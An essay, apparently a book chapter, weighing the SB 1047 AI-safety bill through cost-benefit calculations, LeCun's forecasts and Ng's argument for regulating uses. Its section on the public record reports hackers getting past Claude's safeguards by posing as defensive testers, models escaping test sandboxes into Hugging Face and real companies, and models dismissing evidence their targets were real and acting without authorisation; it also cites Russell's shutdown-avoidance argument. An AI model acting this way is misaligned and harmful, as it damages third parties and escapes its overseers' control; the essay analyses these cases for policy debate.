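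On these numbers, a legislator who worried only about harms near the bill's $500 million threshold should have voted against it. One who thought an AI-assisted disaster with 10,000 deaths had a 1 percent chance of happening each year should have voted for the bill, while agreeing with opponents that the disaster probably wouldn't happen in any given year. The calculation also helps when nobody can estimate a harm's probability precisely, as long as all the reasonable estimates fall on the same side of the break-even probability. It doesn't help if they range from 0.01 to 5 percent, because some would then support the bill and others would not.

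The largest omission from this calculation may be in C, which should include the value of useful things that people don't build because of the law. If those were worth another $1 billion a year, the break-even probability for the $100 billion harm would rise from 0.5 to 10.5 percent. The calculation also leaves out how the costs are distributed. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a costly policy needs more explanation when its costs fall unevenly, as they would if a law discouraged open models and the people who used them got nothing in return.

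The reduction in risk is also a guess, perhaps a worse one than the probability. It should count only what the law adds to the precautions developers would take anyway, and the largest developers had already promised to test their models. If developers would have done half the work voluntarily, the law's cost and its effect might both halve, leaving the break-even point unchanged. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that anyone could define the risk "without precautions", because companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of making a product that sells. A badly designed law could also raise the risk, for example by driving development to places with weaker security, and then no probability of harm would justify the law.

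One set of duties can reduce many harms of different sizes at once, so a calculation of the law's benefits should include them all. The calculation also leaves out the value of what the state and the public learn from audits and incident reports. That information could be very valuable if the main complaint about a harm is that nobody has the evidence to judge it.

### Laws that produce evidence

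*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can make that evidence harder to get. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label is a process rule. The paper argues that ignorance about a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner.

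Their first reason is that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies know most about their own systems and have little incentive to publish what goes wrong. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some effects are also harder to measure than others, and there is no data on unprecedented ones. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Those nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because even if each launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would happen 39 percent of the time.

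The reply fits SB 1047 fairly well. The bill contained versions of at least seven of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend, including risk assessments, outside checks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a court's power to compare one developer's safety documents with another's. But the bill's release ban and shutdown requirement went beyond process. Casper and colleagues ask developers only to document whether they have a shutdown procedure. Someone who accepted their whole argument could have supported the bill's reporting duties but wanted more evidence before supporting the release ban.

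They are less persuasive about cost. They call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible", which is reasonable for a form but not obviously so for a yearly audit. They also draw a comparison with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, printing a passage from a letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom beside statements by a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965 and a physicist who opposed action on climate change in 1990, and inviting the reader to guess which is which. The similarity is striking, but people use much the same words to ask for more evidence when a danger turns out to be imaginary.

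Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in December 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understood the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues quote him as an example of the demand they criticise. Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but developers hold much of the information needed to do so, and Casado's rule gives them no reason to share it.

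### The public record since 2024

Much more evidence has become public since the veto, nearly all of it about cyberattacks. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude model to try to break into the systems of about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic believed with high confidence was working for the Chinese state, succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. The attackers got round the model's safeguards by claiming to be doing defensive tests. The model also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

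By autumn 2026 such attacks no longer required the resources of a state. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) described a single hacker whose AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. The agents tried over 1,200 sites and used about $5,000 worth of AI services, or roughly $50 per successful breach, according to Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (2026). Most of the targets were online stores. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) adds that Reuters could not establish whether the hacker had stolen any data.

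The known cases closest to the bill's clause on critical infrastructure came in the summer of 2026. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device common in water systems. In some towns the attacks changed the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the same time, Iran-backed hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, with no effect on the wider electricity supply. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) quotes a security specialist who had "medium confidence" that one group was behind both. The public reports don't establish whether AI was used in the British attack, or which model wrote the script used in the American ones. The experts Sabin interviewed thought AI had reduced the time and skill attackers needed, but had not fundamentally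 changed how they got in.

In other cases nobody intended an attack on a real target. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during hacking exercises. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

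At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) took a harsher view and added a fourth case. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. One model had stopped when it realised it was attacking a real company, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode from earlier points. In simulated versions of the exercise, the worst-behaved model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer ones about 30 percent. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. The models had also been running without the safeguards used in its public products. The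 UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access, and that it took unauthorised actions.

No publicly known event met SB 1047's definition of a critical harm. None caused mass casualties, nobody has reported damage close to $500 million from any of them, and most of the targets were not critical infrastructure. The test incidents come close to meeting the definition's conduct requirement, since the models were acting with little supervision and a person who knowingly did the same could face serious charges, but they caused far too little damage. They might have counted as reportable safety incidents, which included a model acting without a user's request, though lawyers could have disputed this because the testers had asked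 the models to attack other targets.

NetChoice's objection therefore still holds for the catastrophes themselves. The claim that there is no known mechanism is now much weaker, at least for cyberattacks. Models have carried out most of the steps of real intrusions, and some have attacked real companies that they were not asked to target. "Science fiction" no longer fairly describes that part of the bill, though none of these cases involved a machine with ambitions of its own.

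The events have also made the probability of attacks with AI easier to estimate, because these attacks now have prices and success rates, which are the beginnings of a reference class. Researchers could try to extrapolate from many small attacks to a rare large one, as astronomers do with asteroids. The result would be much shakier, because attackers choose their targets and AI improves every few months. For extinction, the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described is as bad as it was in 2024.

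It is still unclear whether a critical harm is improbable, because a little over two years without one is weak evidence. If the chance were 10 percent a year, two years would pass without a critical harm 81 percent of the time. If it were 0.5 percent a year, the break-even figure for the $100 billion harm, they would do so 99 percent of the time. The record is evidence against a prediction of critical harm almost every year, but none of the bill's prominent supporters had predicted that.

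## Yann LeCun's forecast that dangerous AI is far off

Among the bill's main opponents, LeCun came closest to answering the supporters' forecast with one of his own. He thought the AI systems people feared would need abilities that nobody yet knew how to build. Li, Ng and Andreessen Horowitz argued mostly about the bill's effects.

His posts about SB 1047 gave this conclusion without much of the reasoning. In a line quoted in The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech*, he wrote that the regulation of AI research was "predicated on the illusion of 'existential risks'" pushed by a few "delusional think tanks". When employees of AI companies backed the bill in September 2024, he blamed their "distorted view" on inexperience, on "naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and on wild overestimates of their employers' lead, VentureBeat reported.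 The reasons are in his papers, talks and interviews. Put together, they make an argument in five steps:

1. To escape human control, an AI system would have to understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan.
2. Language models can't do these things, or can do them only in a primitive way.
3. Larger language models won't be enough, because the missing abilities need a different kind of system.
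4. That kind of system is at least a decade from human level, and it will improve gradually enough for engineers to make it safe along the way.
5. Restricting AI research now therefore guards against an imaginary danger, at a real cost.

### What LeCun thinks language models lack

LeCun explained most of this in March 2024, a month after Wiener introduced the bill, in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. LeCun said that people, by contrast, usually plan what to say before choosing the words. He thought a model's answers were more like the automatic replies people give when they are distracted.

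His talks from 2023 onwards also included a calculation. It assumes that each word has a small probability e of making an answer wrong, and that the error is never corrected. The chance that an answer of n words is right is then (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of being right, and an answer of 10,000 words has a chance of less than 0.005 percent. On these assumptions, a model would almost always fail at long tasks unless errors were extremely rare.

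In the interview LeCun also compared the amount of data that models and children learn from. He estimated that a large model is trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes, or fifty times as much. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and acting in the world. He thought this explained why a model could pass the bar exam while no machine could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can.

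Fridman objected that language is already a compressed record of what people know, so a byte of text may be worth many bytes of video. That seems right, and the comparison has other problems. Much of what reaches the eye hardly changes from one moment to the next, and people who are blind from birth still learn to reason and plan. The calculation shows that children have access to far more raw data than language models do, but not that a system needs that much.

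LeCun's alternative is a "world model". In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he described this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. A machine with a good world model could compare the predicted results of different sequences of actions and choose the best one. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn to reason and plan in this way. The design he proposed has six modules, including a perception module, the world model, a "cost" module that scores how undesirable a predicted state is, and an "actor" that proposes actions (Meta AI, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*).

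The hard part is learning the world model. A system can assign a probability to every word in a dictionary, but not to every possible frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, nobody can predict the texture of the carpet before it comes into view. LeCun said his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to get systems to predict video in full detail and had essentially failed. His preferred method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of the missing part and ignores details that don't matter.

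This design is also the basis of LeCun's optimism about safety. He agreed with critics who said that language models "are not controllable". But a system that chooses actions by minimising a cost function could have safety rules built into that function, making it safe "by design not by fine-tuning", as he put it in a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The idea is attractive, though someone would still have to write the rules correctly. LeCun accepted that engineers would get some wrong and have to fix them as they went.

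### Why the argument fits a takeover better than misuse

LeCun argued that even very capable AI would not take over. He expected it to arrive in stages, with machines reaching the intelligence of a cat or a parrot before that of a person, and said "smart AI police" could deal with any that went rogue. He also argued that intelligent machines would not want power, because the desire to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals. Orangutans, he said, are almost as smart as people but have no such desire.

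Stuart Russell, who supported the bill, had answered the last point years earlier. He argued that a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Such a machine would not seek status, but it could still be dangerous if it pursued its task without regard for anything else.

LeCun's favourite comparison was with jet engines, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of gradual improvement, without a general theory of jet safety or a separate safety department. This history supports his argument less than it seems to, because aviation regulators test and certify new engine designs before airlines can use them. LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI was safer than building jets if there were proper safety standards, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. SB 1047's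 supporters could have agreed with that, but they and LeCun disagreed about who should set the standards and when.

The larger problem is that SB 1047 did not depend on an AI takeover, so a reader could accept all of LeCun's argument about human-level AI and still worry about criminals using a capable model. Two of the bill's three specific kinds of critical harm mainly involved people misusing a model. The third, serious crimes by a model acting with little oversight, did not require superhuman intelligence. *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that Wiener and two of the bill's co-sponsors were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction.

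LeCun said in the March 2024 interview that a growing number of studies had found language models no more helpful for making biological weapons than a search engine and a library. He also thought that instructions were the easy part. He said that a team of 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen before one worked, and that laboratory work is similar. This is a serious argument, and it rightly focuses on marginal risk, the risk that the models add. But the studies tested existing models, while the bill was about models larger than any released at the time.

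He also claimed, wrongly, that nobody had ever used biological weapons, "not even countries", because they could not protect their own populations. The Japanese army used them in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Fear of infecting one's own side also restrains terrorists less than it restrains governments. None of his points applies to cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

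LeCun met only part of the standard for a full answer described earlier. He responded to some of the supporters' evidence and gave a rival estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, but he gave no probability for any of the harms in the bill. He stated the other side's forecast poorly, since most of the bill's supporters were not predicting "existential risks", and "inexperience" is an odd explanation for a view that Hinton shared. He took the harm from too much regulation seriously, warning that AI startups would "just die" without open models. But he called the idea that a small mistake could be fatal "ridiculous" and did not consider how much harm a large one could do.

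LeCun never said plainly what would change his mind. His list of four missing abilities could have served as a test if he had attached a task and a score to each.

### How the predictions have fared

Some of LeCun's claims were specific enough to check. The table includes statements about what models could do at the time, because he used them to argue that progress would be slow.

| When | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
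|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | LLMs "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan" | Failed as a guide to what LLMs would do in software and mathematics |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI will take "at least a decade and probably much more" | Open until at least 2034 |
| September 2024 | Supporters of SB 1047 overestimate near-term progress | Too vague to score |
| January 2025 | Nobody knows how to build AI agents | Failed |
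| January 2025 | A new kind of AI architecture will emerge within three to five years | Open until 2030, and vague |
| Mid-2026 | No human-level AI in the next two or three years | Open until 2028 or 2029 |

LeCun's claims about planning and agents have held up worst. At Davos in January 2025, he again listed the four missing abilities and said LLMs were "not capable of any of this", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He added that people were talking about agentic AI but nobody knew how to do it. Eight months later, hackers were using Claude to do most of the work of an espionage campaign.

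METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. On its largely software-based tasks, this "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of tasks. The figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour task is more than three working days, and a model can hardly complete one without something that deserves to be called planning. The (1 − e)^n calculation failed because an agent can run its program, see that it doesn't work and try again, so errors no longer accumulate as the formula assumes.

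Mathematics is an even clearer case. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

LeCun had already changed his position by then. In a mid-2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said that language models were smart in only two areas, coding and mathematics, where they could "invent new things a little bit". He explained that reasoning in these fields is closely tied to language, and that a computer can automatically check whether a program or a proof is correct. "A little bit" soon became an understatement, but his explanation is plausible and fits the evidence better than his 2024 claims.

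LeCun now makes an exception for tasks whose results are easy to check, which also makes his forecast less reassuring in the debate over SB 1047. Breaking into a computer system is largely a matter of code, and an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. If models are strong at such tasks, they are likely to be strong at hacking, so the exception covers much of one of the harms the bill was written to prevent.

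Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the exception may be too narrow as well. In this test, a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. LeCun could fairly reply that these puzzles are set in small, tidy worlds with few possible moves, and so are more like language than like a kitchen.

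LeCun has been most nearly right about the physical world. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he said "language is easy" and pointed to the absence of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars. The same gap between language and physical skill may limit biological attacks. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 led most forecasters to slightly lower their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, which lends some support to his argument about practical skill. But OpenAI's o3 had by then matched top virologists at troubleshooting experiments, which is the kind of help he had said a model couldn't give.

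LeCun's complaint about the employees' "distorted view" can't be judged right or wrong, because neither he nor they gave a date. AI has since progressed very fast, at least in software and mathematics, so the evidence somewhat favors the employees' view of its capabilities.

None of this shows that they were right about the danger. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis harms nobody, and a model that can work for 27 hours may be used to fix a company's accounting software. The results matter because LeCun had argued that the risk was low because AI's abilities were weak. Where those abilities are no longer weak, he needs another reason to think the risk is low.

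### LeCun's position since the veto

Since 2025 LeCun has relied more on other reasons, including the motives of the people giving the warnings. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported the espionage campaign, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation. LeCun replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture is when an industry, or one company in it, bends the rules to its own advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made the same accusation.

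The suspicion has some basis, since a large company can usually afford compliance better than its smaller rivals. But a company can also profit from a true report. This one concerned Anthropic's own closed model, so it embarrassed the company and was no direct evidence against open models. Financial interest alone shouldn't disqualify a forecast, since nearly everyone in this debate, including LeCun, has such an interest. He was still at Meta, which gave its models away, and he later founded AMI Labs, which is building world models. AMI Labs raised €1 billion in a single day in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). Its investors are betting that he is right about the limits of language models.

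In January 2026 LeCun gave evidence to a group of British parliamentarians. He advised them, "Do not regulate research and development", and argued that such rules would help the largest companies. He accepted that governments should regulate AI where its deployment could seriously affect people's rights. CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) also quotes his warning that today's agents have "no way of predicting the consequences of their actions before they act", which he called "a very bad way of designing systems".

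These two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile. Agents that can't foresee the effects of their actions may cause harm before anyone deploys them, and that summer some did. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and Anthropic's models attacked real companies during exercises. A law that applied only to deployed products could have missed both.

Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun said in an interview for Fortune that he also had "zero concerns" about these incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and blamed the developers, saying "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes (isolated test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". He was largely right about the sandboxes, as Anthropic's own account of its set-up mistake confirms.

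The rest of his explanation is less convincing. A leak explains how Anthropic's models reached real companies, but not why they dismissed evidence that the targets were real. It also doesn't explain the unauthorised actions in the case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported, where the internet access was deliberate. "Doing what they've been asked to do" is also close to Russell's worry about a machine that pursues its task and ignores everything else. If careless developers caused the incidents, that supports a legal duty of reasonable care, which SB 1047 would have imposed on the largest developers.

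In the same interview LeCun called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" and "crazy". He went further on 22 November 2026, when he replied to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. He wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, when Amodei was its vice-president of research. He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). In June he had criticised the US government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, comparing the policy to a ban on the printing press and saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no".

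GPT-2 is a fair example of a warning that went too far. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to flood the internet with fake news. A Chinese account of the dispute, 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), says that New Scientist called the fears exaggerated the next day. Researchers at Cornell later had people rate the credibility of the models' text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, and a version half its size, already public by then, scored 6.72. Holding back the full model had achieved very little by that stage. But readers found both versions fairly believable, so the scores don't show that the text was harmless.

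The accusation about a ban is weaker. Amodei had written in July 2026 that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. Faisal reports that the company wants compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Such a rule could still stop the release of some open models, which gives LeCun something to object to, but it would not make them all illegal.

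LeCun also did not answer Amodei's point in the video that a developer can monitor a closed model and cut off a user, but loses that control once the weights are public. He had come close to conceding this at Davos in January 2025, when the moderator asked how a model could be both open and safe. He said Meta trained its models to avoid harmful answers and tested them before release, but "there is a limit to how well that works".

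## Andrew Ng's case for regulating uses instead of models

LeCun admitted at Davos that safety training works only up to a point, which was awkward for a defender of open models. Andrew Ng used the same fact to argue against the bill. He reasoned that if nobody knows how to build a model that people can't misuse, the law shouldn't hold developers responsible when someone misuses one. Unlike LeCun's argument, Ng's doesn't seem to depend on a forecast of how powerful AI will become. A reader could expect it to become very powerful and still think the law should govern what people do with it.

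### The motor argument

Ng made this case in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter in his newsletter after the state Senate passed the bill in May 2024, and again in his TIME article of 29 August. He distinguishes technologies, which are tools with many possible uses, from applications, which are products built to meet a particular need. An electric motor, for example, is a technology, and a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine and a guided bomb are applications of it.

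He then imagines a law that makes motor manufacturers liable whenever someone uses a motor to do harm. Manufacturers would either close or make motors "so tiny as to be useless for most applications". The law might prevent some guided bombs, but people would also lose their blenders, cars and dialysis machines. Legislators who focused on applications could instead set safety rules for blenders and ban certain munitions. In TIME, Ng added that a computer maker can't guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack a bank, or a pencil maker that nobody will use its pencils to write illegal speech.

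The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Benefit and harm arise in its applications, so that is where people can judge its safety.
3. A developer can't control what others later do with a model.
4. Liability for those later uses would therefore drive developers to withdraw their models or cripple them.
5. Useful applications vastly outnumber harmful ones, so the public would lose more than it gained.
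6. The law should therefore regulate applications and leave the technology alone.

Ng supported some regulation. In TIME, he praised the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake product reviews and the Defiance Act, a bill on non-consensual sexual deepfakes that the US Senate had passed in July.

Several other critics reached similar conclusions. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) recommended legislating for AI systems rather than models. Howard later added that, according to a California legislative committee, the bill's definition of AI had always been meant for systems, but the final text still attached its duties to models. *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* (Bailey, 2024) compared the bill to penalising car manufacturers for road accidents. In the Stanford Law School interview *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley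 called it "overkill" to apply such safeguards to an AI designed to write poetry. Governor Newsom used a version of the argument in his veto message.

Lemley's example doesn't match the models the bill would have covered. Nobody spends $100 million on computing power to train a model that only writes poems. A startup that adapted a large model for poetry would almost certainly have stayed below the bill's fine-tuning threshold. The bill would have covered the underlying large model, but that model could also write software and answer questions about virology.

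The fifth premise needs an estimate of how much harm the worst uses of AI could do, as well as a count of its uses. Few people would dispute that AI is a general-purpose technology or that most of its uses are good, but ten million helpful conversations about cooking wouldn't offset one epidemic that AI helped cause.

### Where the claim about safety comes from

Ng credited the second premise to Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a model often lacks the context needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A phishing email, for example, may just mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which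 the model has no access to. To be sure that a model never wrote such an email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would need to ask are about ordinary laboratory biology, so a model guaranteed never to help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering work.

Ng's claim is stronger than Narayanan and Kapoor's original. He wrote that safety is a property of applications and not of models, with no exceptions. They allowed a few, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Their essay was mainly about misuse, and they thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents. The AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its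 surroundings, and that blanket statements for either side don't help.

Engineers have traditionally assessed safety for a specific use, as Ng recommends. For instance, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Researchers who study the safety of the largest AI models also ask questions that don't depend on any one use, such as whether a model can evade human control.

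The point about context is also weaker for agents than for chatbots. A model that writes one email has little context, but a model that carries out a whole intrusion has access to the target's systems and the data it is taking. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it detected that the target was real. An attacker can still lie about the purpose, as the hackers who used Claude in 2025 did, and the model has no sure way to check.

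Narayanan and Kapoor didn't want developers to stop testing models. They thought it pointless to test whether people could misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They wanted testers to find out what new things attackers could do with it, such as automating an entire cyberattack, early enough for defenders to prepare. They wanted outsiders to lead this work because developers would rather not look for dangerous abilities. A developer that finds one it can't remove will have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

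SB 1047 would have partly achieved this. The developer would still have run the tests, but the law would have required it to do so.

### What separates motors from explosives

Governments and companies control some general-purpose products themselves, as well as how people use them. Concentrated hydrogen peroxide is a bleach and disinfectant, and also an ingredient of homemade bombs. The European Union forbids sales to the general public above a certain strength unless the buyer has a licence, and it requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and who is asking for it. Aviation regulators certify an engine's design separately from the aircraft, after tests that include firing birds into the engine.

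These products can do more severe harm than Ng's examples, since nobody can kill thousands of people with a pencil. The DNA of a dangerous virus also supplies much more of what an attacker needs than a motor does. A guided bomb may contain a motor, but the explosive does the damage, and the bomber could easily find another motor. The *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023, proposed stricter rules for AI products with more users. The number of users is a sensible guide to the danger of misinformation, but a weapon can be dangerous with only one user.

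The remedies that Ng praised in TIME also work best when the law can find and deter the user. A person who makes a sexual deepfake or sells fake reviews usually has something to lose, and the victim can complain. But a suicide attacker may have nothing to lose, and the victims may be unable to complain.

The last difference is whether a control at the source is effective and imposes little burden. A DNA company can check orders against a list of pathogens without troubling most of its customers, but a pencil factory has no useful way to prevent misuse of its pencils. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a related legal idea, the "least cost avoider", which puts responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

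| Product | Worst plausible harm | Can the law find and deter the user? | Control at the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil | Small | Usually | None that would work |
| Electric motor | Small on its own | Usually | None that would stop misuse |
| Ordinary computer | Large financial losses | Often, but less so abroad | Costly and easy to avoid |
| Concentrated peroxide | Dozens of deaths | Not always | Licences and reports, fairly cheap |
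| Made-to-order DNA | An epidemic | Not always | Screening, fairly cheap |
| Aircraft engine | Hundreds of deaths | A failure may involve no wrongdoer | Certification, costly but accepted |
| Closed model above the bill's threshold | Disputed | Sometimes, through the user's account | Tests, monitoring and bans |
| Open-weight model above the threshold | Disputed | Not always | Tests, mostly before release |

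Aircraft engine certification protects passengers from engines that fail, but nobody expects the manufacturer to prevent hijackings. The precedent therefore supports making AI developers responsible for how a model itself behaves, but not for what criminals do with it. The same distinction applies to Bailey's comparison with cars. Carmakers aren't liable for every drunk driver's crash, but they must meet safety standards and can be liable for defective brakes.

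In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Marcus asked why the AI industry should get a "free pass" when no other industry does. That is an overstatement, since pencil makers get one for nearly everything their customers write. The dispute is about whether an AI developer is more like a pencil maker or a peroxide seller, who doesn't get a free pass.

The table can't settle that, because the two sides disagreed about the worst harm a large model could cause. Unlike a motor, which supplies only force, a model can supply expertise that an attacker may lack. If that expertise is no better than a library's, a model is like a motor and Ng is right. If it could take an amateur most of the way to making a pathogen, a model is more like made-to-order DNA. Ng's argument therefore depends on a forecast of what models could do, and his motor analogy assumes they won't help attackers much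 more than a library would.

The bill was meant to make the same distinction. It had an exception for publicly available information, and it covered only harm that the developer's own conduct had caused or materially enabled. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. A motor manufacturer would normally pass that test.

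### Whether existing criminal law is enough

Regulating uses is also hard in practice, because a general model has too many of them. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count all the applications of a system like ChatGPT, and that regulating them one at a time would be a losing game of "whac-a-mole". He also insisted that some risks come from the model itself. His objection to regulating uses is strong against separate rules for every kind of product but weaker against a general criminal law, because a ban on bank fraud covers every method of committing it.

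Andreessen Horowitz cited laws of that kind in its August letter to Wiener, including federal statutes against weapons of mass destruction, biological weapons and computer crime. The firm argued that legislators should penalise bad conduct rather than target a technology. On this view, SB 1047 would have added "little marginal benefit". The firm also argued that American regulation of technology usually begins when a company offers a product to consumers, which leaves research and development unregulated.

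These statutes can help prevent attacks as well as punish them. The one on biological weapons also covers developing and possessing them, so the police can step in early if they know about a plot. The threat of prison presumably deters many people who might otherwise try.

Criminal punishment deters least in some of the cases the bill was about. Some people who plan mass murder expect to die. Some attackers work for foreign governments and have little to fear from American prosecutors, which was probably true of the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign. A prison sentence also can't undo an epidemic. Bombing was a crime long before the European Union restricted sales of peroxide, so legislators evidently thought criminal law was not enough.

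Criminal law fits even less well when no human intended the harm, because computer crime statutes generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies during exercises, the testers believed the targets were simulated, so a prosecutor could find that no one had knowingly or intentionally broken in. SB 1047 covered such cases, at least for very large harms, in its clause on models acting with limited oversight.

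These incidents also weaken Ng's second premise. In his 2023 statement, Ng described an AI system being tested in a company's data centre, with no outside users, as "essentially a piece of math". In his view, it becomes an application only when engineers build it into a product for a particular purpose. By that definition, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did harm before there was any application to regulate.

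Andreessen Horowitz could have pointed out that SB 1047's largest fines would also have been imposed after the harm occurred. But those fines would have fallen on identifiable companies with a great deal to lose, which are much easier to deter than a suicidal attacker.

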